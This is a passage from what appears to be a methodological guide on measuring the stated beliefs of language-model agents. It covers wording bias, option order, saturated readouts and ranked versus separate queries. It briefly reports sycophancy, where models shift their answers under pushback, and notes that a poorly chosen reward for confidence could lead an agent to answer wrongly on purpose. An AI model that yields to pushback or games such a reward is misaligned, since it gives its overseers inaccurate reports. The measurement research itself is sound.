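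Other results are mixed. Gächter and Renner (2010), in *The effects of (incentivized) belief elicitation in public goods experiments*, found that people tended to contribute more to a common pot when they were paid for accurate beliefs than when they were asked without pay or not asked at all. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2004), in *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, found that stating beliefs had mostly insignificant effects on later choices. *One Step at a Time* (2020), an experiment on cooperation in groups, avoided the risk by keeping belief questions out of the main sessions and putting them to 24 other people. That protects the main results, but the beliefs then come from different people. With a fork, a researcher can get the main results and the beliefs from the same agent.

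Paying subjects for their belief reports creates a separate problem, because it can change how they answer the question. *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation* (Pęski and Stewart, 2026) analyses this problem. Suppose a subject answers a multiple-choice question and then states the probability that her answer is right. She thinks the four options have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 and 0 of being right. The quadratic rule, a common scheme, pays 1 minus the squared error of the stated probability. If she reports honestly, her expected payment for the report is 1 − *q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the probability that her answer is right. She therefore earns 0.76 on average for the report if she chooses the best option, and 1 if she chooses the option she knows is wrong. If a right answer pays less than 0.6, she expects to earn more in total by answering wrongly on purpose.

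Pęski and Stewart call a question incentivizable if some payment scheme meets two conditions whatever the subject believes. Reporting the truth must be the only way to maximise her expected payment, and the best choices in the original task must be the same as if nobody had asked. Let *u*(*a*, *θ*) be what action *a* pays when the true state of the world is *θ*, and let *X*(*a*, *θ*) be the quantity whose expected value the researcher wants to know. A suitable scheme always exists if

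*X*(*a*, *θ*) = *γ*(*a*)[*u*(*a*, *θ*) + *d*(*θ*)] + *κ*(*a*), with *γ*(*a*) ≠ 0.

The question must either be about the chosen action's payoff or be unrelated to the chosen action. In the first case, the payoff may be rescaled, and a term *d* that the action can't influence may be added to it.

Confidence in a single multiple-choice answer passes this test, so the problem in the example comes from the payment rule. A better rule draws a random number *z* between 0 and 1. If the subject's stated probability is at least *z*, she wins a prize if her answer is right; otherwise she wins it with probability *z*. If she reports her true probability *q*, she wins the prize with probability (1 + *q*²)/2. This is 0.58 for her best option and 0.50 for the one she knows is wrong, so the belief payment now favours the same option as the task.

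In any task, a subject can be rewarded for accurately reporting her expected regret, meaning how much lower her payoff will be than that of the best choice in hindsight, without giving her a reason to choose differently. Rewarding her for accurately reporting her probability of scoring above some threshold on a test can distort her answers. In Pęski and Stewart's example, a test repeats one four-option question four times. Repeating her best guess would maximise her expected score, but giving a different answer each time guarantees a score above zero, which she can then predict with full confidence.

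This matters to a developer who trains an agent on both its task results and the accuracy of its stated confidence, because a badly chosen rule could reward predictable failure. It doesn't matter for a probe that carries no reward. The conditions also cover only distortion caused by the reward, so a question that satisfies them can still change a decision by making the subject think.

### When to ask inside the conversation

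If people will question the deployed agent as it works, the questions are part of its normal conditions. An incident agent that has to post its leading theory every 15 minutes will have its earlier theories in context. Testing it only with forked probes would keep those theories out of its context, so the test would not match how the agent will be used. The researcher should put the questions people will ask in the conversation, with the wording and timing they will have in practice, and fork any extra questions that are for the study alone.

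### Testing for leakage

The quickest check is to search the text that the software sent to the model after each probe. If the question or the reply appears there, the fork has failed. This search won't catch a note that the copy saved to a shared file, or an operator's reaction to an answer, so the researcher should also compare what agents do with and without probes.

She starts many runs from the same saved state and randomly assigns each one no probes, forked probes or in-conversation probes. She compares the agent's later actions, such as which log it opens next and whether it rolls back the release. A reliable difference between the unprobed and forked runs suggests a leak. A difference between the unprobed and in-conversation runs measures how much asking changes the agent's behaviour. A fourth group, with an irrelevant question of similar length in the conversation, would show whether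 the interruption alone is responsible.

The comparison should include actions soon after the first probe, because averaging over the whole run could hide an early effect like the one Rutström and Wilcox found. Each run should count as one observation, because actions within a run depend on each other. The response cache has to be off, or the runs in each group will be copies of one another.

Rutström and Wilcox simulated their experiment beforehand to find out how many pairs they needed, and planning the sample size is worthwhile here too. If 50 percent of unprobed agents roll back the release and 70 percent of probed ones do, about 93 runs per group give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Detecting a difference between 50 and 60 percent with the same probability takes nearly 390 runs per group. A test with 20 runs per group that finds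 no difference is weak evidence that the probes were harmless.

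## Asking directly for a stance

A direct stance query specifies the claim, so every answer addresses the same one. If the engineer asks about the 01:55 release at 02:30 and again at 03:00, she can compare the answers without first deciding whether they concern the same cause. She can also ask several agents and have a program count the replies. Ranked lists are harder to compare because the release may be missing from one list and appear under a different name in another.

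A biased question can still show accurately how an agent's answers change over time if the bias stays constant. If a wording always adds ten points to the stated probability, the change in that probability from 02:30 to 03:00 is still correct. But some biases change depending on what happens to the agent between the two times.

### Wording the claim

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, gave eleven models short moral stories, took a verdict on each, then pushed back and asked again. In one answer format, they asked both "was the action wrong?" and "was the action acceptable?". A consistent model says "yes" to exactly one of these, so they define the yes/no bias as

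*β* = P(yes | "wrong?") + P(yes | "acceptable?") − 1.

A negative *β* means that the model leans towards "no" whatever the question. Under pushback, answers shifted in that direction.

Such a shift can look like a change in belief. Suppose a colleague disputes the agent's view of the outage between 02:30 and 03:00, and the engineer asks copies of each saved state two opposite questions.

| Time | "Yes" to "Is the release the main cause?" | "Yes" to "Is the main cause something else?" | *β* | Balanced probability |
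|---|---|---|---|---|
| 02:30 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 03:00 | 0.50 | 0.10 | −0.40 | 0.70 |

The balanced probability is the average of the first answer and one minus the second. If the engineer had asked only the first question, she would report that the agent had lost 20 points of confidence in the release, when it had only become more inclined to say "no". The average removes a bias that moves both answers equally, but it fails when one of them is already near 0 or 1 and can't move any further.

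Huang and Zhang also compared fixed choices with free replies that end in a one-line verdict. Fixed choices weakened the effect of a bare challenge more than the effect of a contrary opinion. When they ranked ten of the models by how far a contrary opinion moved them, the rankings were similar across formats (rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.93). Rankings by the effect of a challenge were less consistent (0.30 to 0.63). A study of which agents give way to challenges could therefore reach different conclusions with fixed choices than with free replies.

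The choice of verb also matters. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, gave ten open models 1,000 statements, half of them false, in the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", with the options yes, no and undeterminable. The right answer is always "yes", because the user has just stated the belief. They then repeated the test with other expressions, 18 in all.

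With "believe", the models were right 28 percentage points more often when X was true than when it was false. The gap was 49 points with "am certain" and 50 with "vaguely remember". With "seriously doubt", the models were right 14 points more often when X was false. Each question repeats the user's own verb, so the fact that "certain" normally requires more confidence than "believe" can't explain the difference between them.

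These questions are about a user's belief, so the figures don't apply to an agent's own stance. But the figures are still a good reason not to switch from "do you believe" to "are you certain" halfway through a study.

### Whose belief the question asks for

Nguyen and Salim attribute the errors to "task confusion", in which the model answers whether a claim is true instead of whether the user believes it. They had another model classify 9,000 of the written reasoning passages, and 43 percent contained fact-checking. When the claim was false, replies with fact-checking were right 25 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for the rest.

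To test whether fact-checking caused the errors, researchers added a sentence telling the models that their job was not fact-checking. Across four ordinary belief verbs, this raised accuracy on false claims from 48 to 81 percent. A sentence that required fact-checking lowered it to 37 percent. So the models could often do the task but fact-checked the claims instead.

A role-playing agent could make the same mistake. In "Do you believe that an infection triggered the symptoms?", "you" may mean the pediatrician or the model making its own assessment of the evidence, and the reply may not reveal whose view the model gave. The "Sherlock mode" explanation in Ask WhAI depends on this distinction. The probe should therefore specify whose belief to report, such as "Answer as the pediatrician in this case" or "Set the role aside and assess the evidence yourself".

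A researcher can check whether an instruction to answer in character works by giving the persona a firm opinion that contradicts the evidence in its context. If the answer follows the evidence anyway, the model is probably reporting what the evidence supports rather than what the persona believes.

Asking what experts believe creates a different problem. In *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing*, Liu and Ren (2026) asked eight models 104 questions, ranging from settled science to matters of taste, in five phrasings. The models replied in short paragraphs. Two judge models labelled each sentence as a report of facts or other people's views, as the model's own stance, or as filler. Liu and Ren then calculated the share of each reply that was stance, excluding filler and sentences the judges disagreed on.

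| What the prompt asked for | Share of stance sentences |
|---|---|
| The model's "take" | 0.27 to 0.48 in most models |
| Mainstream academic or expert opinion | Near zero |
| The range of existing opinions | Near zero |
| The model's "personal position" | Highest overall |
| Whether the model agrees with a user who calls the answer "fairly clear-cut" | Nearly as high, and higher in several models |

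Moving from the expert question to the personal one raised the share by 0.55 for Gemma 3 27B but only 0.09 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An engineer might ask what reliability experts would think of the release because that question sounds more objective. She would probably get a summary of other people's views and might wrongly conclude that the agent had no view of its own. Searching the replies for phrases like "I think" wouldn't help much, because most models responded to the plain request for a "take" by stating positions with almost no first-person phrases.

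Models take a stance more often when the user in the prompt sounds confident, but the stance may not be on the claim being tested. That user says only that the answer is clear-cut, without taking a side. One model replied that it disagreed *that the issue was clear-cut*, which a careless coder could record as disagreement with the claim itself.

The direction of the stance also varied. Liu and Ren compared it across the three prompts that invited a stance and found only modest agreement, with a kappa of 0.22 to 0.49 depending on the model (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Some of the disagreement is probably noise, since they took one reply per prompt and had no human labels to check the judges against. But it means that a prompt that reliably gets an opinion out of a model won't necessarily get the same opinion each time.

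### Which options to offer

The meaning of an option depends on the other options offered. When the choices are "skeptical", "neutral" and "believes", "skeptical" has to cover everything from mild doubt to outright rejection. Adding "rejects", as one version of the Ask WhAI prompt does, makes "skeptical" a milder answer. Replies to the two sets of options are therefore not comparable, even where the labels match.

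The choice that matters most is whether the question lets the model answer "uncertain". *MuSeToM* (Chan, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tested this with stories in which a character holds a belief and then notices something. For example, a barista thinks that a pitcher contains oat milk. If she notices that the foam tastes of almond, she has sufficient reason to change her mind. An almond-milk carton nearby is misleading, because nothing connects it to the pitcher, and a clatter elsewhere in the shop is irrelevant.

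The original question was "Did the event cause the main character [name] to change their belief?" A more neutral version asked which option best described whether the belief had changed, given only what the character knew. Each version had either two answer options or three, the third being that there was not enough information to tell. Four models answered 90 items in all four conditions. The table gives the percentage of replies in which the model answered that the belief had changed.

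| Wording | Options | Sufficient cue | Misleading cue | Irrelevant cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Two | 76.7 | 41.7 | 17.5 |
| Original | Three | 59.2 | 35.0 | 8.3 |
| Neutral | Two | 70.8 | 33.3 | 11.7 |
| Neutral | Three | 66.7 | 27.5 | 8.3 |

Under the original wording, adding an "uncertain" option removed more correct reports of change (21) than mistaken ones on the misleading cues (8). Under the neutral wording, it removed 5 correct reports and 7 mistaken ones. Each figure is based on 120 replies, with one reply per item and condition, so differences as small as 5 or 8 could be chance, but 21 is harder to dismiss.

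The option also reduced the share of "no change" replies. On misleading cues under the original wording, 38.3 percent of replies chose the option, and the share correctly reporting no change fell from 58.3 to 26.7 percent. Looking only at reports of change would miss most of the option's effect. These are judgments about a fictional character, and an agent reporting its own stance may behave differently, but the risk is the same.

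What the uncertainty is about also matters. In this experiment, the third option meant that the *model* couldn't tell what had happened to the character's belief. In another MuSeToM task, an option described the *character* as unsure, and models chose it for about 26 percent of the misleading cues. A bare "neutral" in a stance query could mean that the logs support both answers, that the agent has read nothing relevant, or that it would rather not commit itself. The engineer would respond differently to each. If the logs conflict, she needs a decisive test, and if the agent has read nothing relevant, it should keep reading. She could offer "the evidence points both ways" and "I have not seen enough evidence" as separate options.

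*QSTN* (2025), a software framework for putting questionnaires to language models, can automatically remove the "don't know" option, add or remove a middle category, and reverse the order of the answers. Removing "neutral" on copies of one saved state shows which way the agent leans when it has to choose. If nearly all the "neutral" replies turn into "skeptical", the agent was leaning that way when it answered "neutral", whereas an even split means it probably had no lean.

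### The order and labels of the options

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) measured the effect of option order on models answering survey questions as members of demographic groups. Reversing the options moved the average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, towards whichever options came later. This happened whether researchers assigned the group by persona prompt or by fine-tuning. If a question always listed "skeptical", "neutral" and "believes" in that order, scored as 0, 0.5 and 1, a shift of that size would move the average answer towards "believes" by two-fifths of the distance between neighbouring categories.

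The order of the answer options may affect a model's stated opinions more than the wording of the instructions does. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) asked four model families many versions of factual and opinion questions, with random sampling turned off. Their consistency ratio is the share of a question's versions that produce the model's most common answer. On opinion questions, the ratio was 0.933 when they replaced words with near synonyms, 0.888 when they paraphrased the instruction, 0.771 when they changed the option labels, and 0.328 when they reordered the options.

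The last figure may exaggerate the effect. Kamal and colleagues describe converting substituted labels back to the original options before scoring, but they don't describe this step for reordered options. If they compared letters, a model that chose the same answer every time would look inconsistent whenever reordering changed that answer's letter. The factual questions give some reason to suspect this, because consistency under reordering was only 0.485 on them, although a model that knows the answer should mostly choose it in any position. Converting every reply to the text of the chosen option before scoring would avoid this problem when the measure is reused.

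Sometimes the order of the answer options changes a model's scores but not the comparison the researcher cares about. Nguyen and Salim tested "Yes" in each of the three positions in their menu. One small Gemma model's accuracy on false claims was 79 percent with "Yes" first, 60 percent with it second and 68 percent with it third. Yet at every position, all ten models were more accurate on true claims than on false ones.

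The standard remedy is counterbalancing, which here means asking the question with the options in every order and averaging the results. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* used a simpler version, reversing the order for half of the replies. With three options, reversal always leaves "neutral" in the middle, so it can't show whether models choose an option more often because it is in that position. Using all six orders can, though an odd order such as "neutral, believes, skeptical" may itself affect the answers. The letters that label the options also need to be counterbalanced.

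Averaging over question forms in this way goes back to *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked 28 models each question in six forms, using three templates with two option orders each. They saw that an average can hide disagreement between answers to different forms. If one form gives "believes" a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.01, the average is 0.50, the same as if the model had been undecided both times.

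They therefore also reported *question-form consistency*. They measured the distance between each form's answer distribution and the average distribution over all forms, then subtracted the mean of these distances from 1. A model that is undecided under both forms scores 1, while the model that swings from 0.99 to 0.01 scores about 0.08. Reports should always give this score alongside the average over forms.

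### When nearly every answer is certain

A readout is *saturated* when it gives almost all the probability to one answer, whatever the question. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, found this in a small Qwen model. Kang read the token probabilities of the two permitted answers to each question in 18 pairs, most from old opinion polls. Kang classed a pair as saturated if more than half of its readings gave one answer a probability over 99 percent. Seventeen of the 18 pairs were saturated. When the prompt told the model to answer as a survey respondent in a given year, 7 of the 8 pairs Kang could test this way were saturated.

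The readings were sensitive to how the answers were labelled. Thirteen pairs used the letters A and B for the answers, and Kang ran each pair with the letters both ways round. For four of them, swapping the letters changed the outcome of the study's statistical test, which compares how often two answers disagree in each question order. For one pair, the test statistic was −0.56 with one labelling and +0.92 with the other, so the average of +0.18 describes neither result. The readings looked sound in other respects. Almost no probability went to tokens other than the two answers, and in spot checks the readings agreed with text sampled from the model.

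Saturation is a serious problem for measuring belief change. As an invented example of a model that switches sharply at a threshold, suppose the log-odds of "believes" against "skeptical" equal 100 × (*b* − 0.5), where *b* is the probability the agent gives to the claim.

| Change in *b* | Strength of the evidence | Log-odds of "believes" | Probability of "believes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 to 0.80 | 2.7 times as likely if the claim is true | 10 to 30 | 1.00 to 1.00 |
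| 0.45 to 0.55 | 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true | −5 to 5 | 0.01 to 0.99 |

The agent's reported stance doesn't change in the first row, where it has read fairly strong evidence, but in the second row weaker evidence appears to change its mind. A researcher who saw only the last column would rank the two events in the wrong order.

Repeating the question doesn't help, because nearly every reply will be the same. The noise floor will look close to zero, which the researcher may mistake for precision. Unrounded log-odds can preserve some information, as they do in the first row. But a model's preference for certain labels also affects the log-odds, so the researcher should first confirm that they rise and fall with evidence of known strength.

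A researcher can avoid this problem by asking for a numerical probability, or can use the sharp switch by asking a series of questions with explicit thresholds. The first question might be "Is the probability that the release was the main cause above 30 percent?" The researcher then repeats it with 50, 70 and 90 percent, using a fresh copy of the saved state each time. An agent with *b* = 0.60 should say "yes" at 30 and 50 and "no" at 70 and 90. At *b* = 0.80 it should also say "yes" at 70, so the series detects the change that the single question missed. If an agent says "no" at 50 and "yes" at 70, its answers aren't tracking a probability, and the researcher should not infer one from them.

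Kang tested only one small model, and other models or formats may produce more spread. But Smolin and Wilder found nearly sharp thresholds in the decisions of much more capable models, so it is worth screening for saturation before a study begins. This only requires running the probe on a few dozen varied states and counting the readings above 0.99.

### The researcher supplies the hypothesis

The main drawback of asking directly for a stance is that the question introduces a hypothesis the agent might never have raised. The question may also work as a hint, because people tend to ask about causes they already suspect, and a model could reasonably treat the question as weak evidence for the claim.

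The engineer can estimate how much the format inflates the agent's reported belief by asking about rival claims in the same words, each time using a separate copy of the agent's state. Suppose the agent gives probabilities of 0.60 to the release being the main cause, 0.50 to the database and 0.40 to the disk. Only one of them can be the main cause, so the probabilities should add up to at most 1, but they add up to 1.50. At least one of them is too high, and the 0.60 may be partly due to the question asking about the release.

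A decoy claim, for which the context contains no evidence, provides a baseline. The irrelevant cues in MuSeToM served this purpose. Under the original wording with two options, models reported a change of belief for 17.5 percent of irrelevant cues and 41.7 percent of misleading ones, so some of the changes reported for misleading cues probably reflect a general tendency to report change. The difference between the two rates was steadier than either rate, staying between 19 and 27 percentage points in all four conditions while the rate for irrelevant cues halved.

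The engineer could include an expired certificate as a decoy at both 02:30 and 03:00. If the agent's belief in the release rises by 15 points and its belief in the certificate doesn't change, it has probably responded to evidence about the release. If both rise by 15 points, the more likely explanation is that the agent has become more willing to agree with any suggestion. Neither the rivals nor the decoy will reveal a cause she hasn't thought of.

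## Asking for a ranked list first

A ranked list can turn up causes that the engineer hasn't thought of. If she asks for the five most likely causes of the outage, the agent may name an expired certificate that she hadn't mentioned and that didn't appear in the logs. But she can't control which claims the answer covers, and she has to infer from their places on the list how strongly the agent believes each one.

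### What the request changes

The model has to generate the hypotheses before anyone can assess them. It writes the list from top to bottom, so the probability of a list of causes *h*₁ to *h*₅ is

P(*h*₁ | *s*, *q*) × P(*h*₂ | *s*, *q*, *h*₁) × … × P(*h*₅ | *s*, *q*, *h*₁, …, *h*₄).

This procedure does not make the model compare five finished candidates. Unless the model reasons first, the top entry may be there because it is a stock phrase or because it appeared in the last log entry. The model may also omit a cause that rarely comes up in writing about outages, even if it would call that cause likely when asked directly.

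The model writes each entry with the earlier ones in its context. After "memory leak in the 01:55 release", it may continue with more software faults, or it may switch to hardware because lists in its training data tend to be varied. Either way, the reply will contain candidates that the agent might never have raised while working. A forked probe, which asks the question in a copy of the run, keeps these candidates out of the agent's own run, but they can still influence the rest of the reply.

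A fixed length also forces weak entries, because a request for five causes produces five even when the evidence supports only two. A small pilot in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) suggests that requiring several different answers can increase error. GPT-4o-mini estimated probabilities on a whole-number scale from 0 to 7. Its average error was 6.1 percentage points when it gave one answer and 14.1 when it had to give five different ones. Letting Qwen3-8B repeat a value reduced its error on a similar task from 27.7 points to 21.7. Each figure comes from only four to six problems, and the models were estimating one quantity, not naming causes.

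Finally, a list spreads probability over more items, so even the top entry can get a low probability when the agent is quite sure of the general answer. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, using factual questions with one, two, four or six right answers. They asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for several candidates with a confidence for each. Its confidence fell from 81.9 percent on questions with one right answer to 56.9 percent on questions with six, because it divided its confidence among the right answers. Its accuracy rose from 48.0 to 61.7 percent over the same range, because it had more ways to be right.

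### Does spelling out a possibility make it seem likelier?

In people, spelling out possibilities can change the judgment itself. According to *support theory*, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, people judge descriptions of events, and two descriptions of one event can get different probabilities. Each description has some degree of support *s*, and the judged probability of *A* as opposed to *B* is

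*s*(*A*) / [*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*)].

Unpacking *A* into parts *A*₁ and *A*₂ can raise its support but not lower it, so *s*(*A*) ≤ *s*(*A*₁) + *s*(*A*₂).

Suppose "the release" has a support of 2 and "something else" has 3, so the release has a probability of 0.40. Unpacking "something else" into the database, the disk and a traffic spike might raise its support to 3.5, which lowers the release's probability to 0.36. Unpacking the release instead into a memory leak and a bad configuration file might raise the release's support to 2.5 and its probability to 0.45. If models behaved like this, a list could raise or lower a claim's probability, depending on which side it described in more detail.

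*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested two of the theory's predictions on two models. The tests used 160 short texts, each with three possible labels, of which exactly one applied. The models were Jev, a commercial system that returns probabilities instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B, an open model.

The theory predicts that separate judgments of three or more exhaustive possibilities will add up to more than 1. Jev's three probabilities added up to 1.14 on average, but Qwen showed no such excess. The theory also predicts that "the label is either B or C" will seem likelier than "the label is not A", although the two mean the same thing here. Neither model showed this unpacking effect.

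Even Jev's 1.14 could have an explanation other than support theory. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) attributes the same pattern in people to random noise. Suppose a person remembers cases in which an event did or didn't happen, and misreads a fraction *d* of each kind as the other. An event with probability *p* then gets an average estimate of (1 − 2*d*)*p* + *d*, and the estimates for *n* exclusive and exhaustive events add up to 1 + (*n* − 2)*d*. With *d* = 0.1, the estimates for two events add up to 1, as people's do on average, and the estimates for five add up to 1.3.

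A *d* of 0.14 would reproduce Jev's total for three labels. But under the noise account, the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. Jev's sums averaged 1.054, with a 95 percent interval that excludes 1, so Jev also seems to have some general leaning towards "yes".

Li and colleagues found no unpacking effect, but that result is harder to apply to open-ended lists. Every question they asked began by defining all three labels, so "either B or C" introduced no new possibilities. An engineer who asks about "something else" and then about the disk, the certificate and the traffic may be reminding the agent of possibilities it had not generated. To test for this, she can ask on one copy of the saved state how likely it is that the release caused the outage, and on another how likely it is that the release caused it through a memory leak, a bad configuration file or any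 other fault. The two claims are equivalent, so a reliable difference between the answers would be an unpacking effect.

### Several causes or several estimates

Researchers use "multiple candidates" to mean either a list of rival hypotheses or *multi-estimate elicitation*, which asks for several probability estimates for a single claim, usually with a weight for each.

In an example from Jhang, a man called Tomasz hikes with a camera and keeps a list of bird species, and the claim is that he drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. Asked for one probability, the model gave 2 percent. Asked for five, it gave these:

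| Estimate | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

Weighting each estimate by its plausibility gives a mean of 1.925 percent. When the list contains causes instead of estimates, the researcher weights each cause by its plausibility and adds up the weights of the causes that fit the claim.

Most recent experiments asked models for several estimates of one claim. Their results are relevant to ranked lists because both formats make a model write several candidates in one reply and divide weight among them. But these experiments can't show what happens when new hypotheses enter the context.

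### One estimate against five

The largest of these experiments is *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026), with 15 configurations (a model plus its settings and the software used to call it) and 23,400 planned questions. Each item has an image caption, a statement about the scene, a sentence that makes the statement more likely and one that makes it less likely. In separate calls, Jhang asked for the probability of the statement before any new information, after the supporting sentence and after the opposing one. Jhang asked for a single probability in half of the conditions and five weighted ones in the other half, then combined the five into a weighted mean.

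Jhang counted an answer as extreme if it was at most 5 percent or at least 95 percent. Movement is the average change in the expected direction. If *p*₀ is the first probability and *p*₊ and *p*₋ are the answers after the supporting and opposing sentences, it equals

½[(*p*₊ − *p*₀) + (*p*₀ − *p*₋)] = ½(*p*₊ − *p*₋).

The first answer cancels out, so an odd starting point can't distort the measure.

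| Model | Extreme answers, one estimate | Extreme answers, five | Movement in points, one estimate | Movement in points, five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 42.0% | 4.9% | 20.0 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.6% | 4.3% | 18.6 | 10.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 14.4% | 4.2% | 17.6 | 15.3 |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 25.2% | 14.4% | 25.3 | 22.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 32.3% | 23.3% | 28.3 | 24.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24.0% | 17.5% | 22.0 | 22.5 |

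Asking for a ranked list first reduced the proportion of extreme answers in all 15 configurations, by 0.065 to 0.391. The change in movement ranged from −13.7 to +0.5 points. The small gain was for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and could easily be chance. In general, the format reduced movement most in small models.

Fewer extreme answers can be useful because an agent that starts at 100 percent cannot go higher, so supporting evidence will seem to have no effect on it. But the five-estimate format may produce fewer extreme answers partly by compressing all answers toward some middling value *c*, so that the agent reports (1 − *λ*)*p* + *λc* instead of *p*. Every reported change would then be multiplied by 1 − *λ*, even though the evidence affected the agent just as much. The value of *λ* would be about 0.68 for OLMo-2 and about 0.10 for gpt-6.1-sol.

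Compression can't be the whole explanation, because it would never reverse the direction of a change. The share of supporting sentences that moved Qwen3-8B's answer the wrong way rose from 14 percent with one estimate to 34 percent with five. Some sentences that had left its answer unchanged in the one-estimate format moved it in the right direction when it gave five, and others moved it in the wrong one. Rounding may hide small changes, and the five-estimate format avoids that problem but makes the answers more scattered.

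The experiment also varied the evidence, introducing the new sentence either as something "you learned" or with "Someone said that". Hearsay reduced movement in 13 of the 15 configurations, by 2.0 to 8.9 points. In OLMo-2, hearsay reduced movement by 4.8 points and the five-estimate format reduced it by 13.7. Someone who compared two studies of that model without noticing that their formats differed could easily mistake the format's effect for a difference in how the model treats evidence.

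None of this shows which format is more accurate. People labelled the direction in which each sentence should move the probability, but not the size of the change, so a smaller change could be more accurate.

### The weights and the averages

The apparent size of an update also depends on how the researcher combines the candidates. Jhang compared three measures on the replies already collected: the estimate with the highest weight, the weighted mean and the plain mean. Relative to a single estimate, gpt-oss-120b moved 1.7 points more by the first measure, 2.3 less by the second and 5.9 less by the third. The measures ranked in that order, from most movement to least, in 14 of the 15 configurations. The exception was OLMo-2, whose weights often didn't add up to 1.

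In one item, a woman is using a computer, and the new information is that she is standing at a counter in an Apple store, which should make the statement less likely. A small Gemma model gave the most weight to an estimate that assumed the computer was a demonstration unit, and smaller weights to estimates that assumed she had brought in her own laptop for repair. Its top-weighted estimate fell from 75 to 15 percent and its weighted mean fell from 49.6 to 32.5, but its plain mean rose from 20 to 37. A researcher who chose the measure after seeing these numbers could report a large update, a modest one or one in the wrong direction.

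Asking for weights can matter more than using them. In a follow-up on 30 items, Jhang asked two small OpenAI models for five estimates, with and without weights. GPT-4o-mini's average movement was 21.6 points with a single estimate, 13.2 with five weighted estimates and 18.7 with five unweighted ones. Without weights, the five estimates clustered much more closely, so the reply contained less information about uncertainty.

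The *Multi-Estimate Elicitation* paper used problems with known answers to separate the effect of asking for weights from the effect of applying them. When Jhang added a request for weights to the prompt, the average error on probability problems rose by 2.75 percentage points. Applying the weights instead of ignoring them in the same reply changed the error by only about 0.05 points. The choice of average barely mattered here but made a very large difference in the Apple store item, so a researcher can't assume in advance that it is harmless.

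Asking for several estimates does not always reduce bias. In one test, the prompt told the model that an event had happened and asked how likely it was, so the right answer was 100 percent. Asking for five estimates increased gpt-oss-120b's error by 10.7 points and reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's by 4.2 points. The format needs testing on the specific model being used, with evidence that should move the estimate in a known direction.

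### Joint and separate questions

A ranked list is a *joint query*, meaning that the model answers about several things in one reply. The engineer could instead ask about each cause in a *separate query*, using a fresh copy of the saved state each time. *Elicitation Matters* (Lei and Cooper, 2026) compared the two approaches. The researchers gave models a few points on an unknown curve and asked for its height at other positions, either one per call or all in one reply.

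The joint answers formed smoother, more coherent curves but matched the original observations less well. Each value depended on the values the model had already written, so an early error could affect the later ones. A joint reply could therefore look confident throughout and still differ greatly from the next joint reply. The joint format also weakened the effect of other instructions. When Lei and Cooper warned that the points did not determine a unique curve, the separate answers appropriately spread out in the uncertain regions, while the joint answers changed much less.

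If the same is true of lists of causes, weights that add up to 1 are no evidence that the agent has read the logs correctly. A poor first entry, picked by chance, may influence the other four, and the only way to measure how much is to ask fresh copies of the agent for the list again.

Separate answers have the opposite weakness, which is that they can contradict one another. The three rival causes of the outage, for example, got probabilities that added up to 1.50. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, detect such contradictions with a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that loses money for whoever accepts it, whatever happens. If an agent gives 0.6 and 0.5 to the only two possible outcomes, a bookmaker can sell it a bet on each at those prices, collect 1.10 and pay out 1. Filbry et al. put related questions to models both in separate chats and in one chat, and regard the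 single chat as the easier test of consistency.

Jhang found a small difference of this kind. Under the rules of probability, "he drives a truck and belongs to a birdwatching club" can't be more likely than "he drives a truck". Four configurations, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and gpt-6.1-sol, gave the first statement a probability 2.3 to 3.4 points higher, relative to the second, when the questions came separately than when they came together. Showing both statements at once may have prompted the models to apply the rule, or the models may have adjusted later numbers to fit earlier ones. In other problems with three exhaustive options, collecting all three probabilities in one reply and rescaling them to add up to 1 reduced one measure of error, but Jhang could not confirm that it made the answers more accurate.

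These contradictions may matter less in the strongest agents. Filbry and colleagues report that models generally break Bayes' rule when they answer without reasoning, but that reasoning and the ability to run code drastically improve their updates. Agents that must give an immediate one-line answer lose that advantage.

### Ranking and rating

A model's rankings and ratings of the same material can disagree. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had 13 models assess six answers to each of 650 questions. Each model scored every answer individually and chose the better answer in every pair. GPT-5-Chat's scores and choices agreed for 77.7 percent of pairs when the answers varied widely in quality, but for 41.5 percent when the six answers were similar because one model had written them all. No other model's scores and choices agreed more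 often on either set.

Ties probably help explain why agreement was below 50 percent, the rate expected from tossing a coin. Two similar answers can easily get the same score, and the judge may also call a pair equal. Inconsistent verdicts explain more of the low agreement. On the hard set, GPT-5-Chat gave inconsistent verdicts for 43.6 percent of pairs when the two answers swapped places, so its choices could hardly have matched any fixed set of scores.

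Feng and colleagues suspected that the judges were changing their criteria from pair to pair. They had a model write out its criteria once for each question and apply them to every pair, which reduced the inconsistency between the two orders by 16.1 percent. An engineer can similarly state in every prompt whether "most likely" refers to, for example, the main cause of the outage or the event that set it off.

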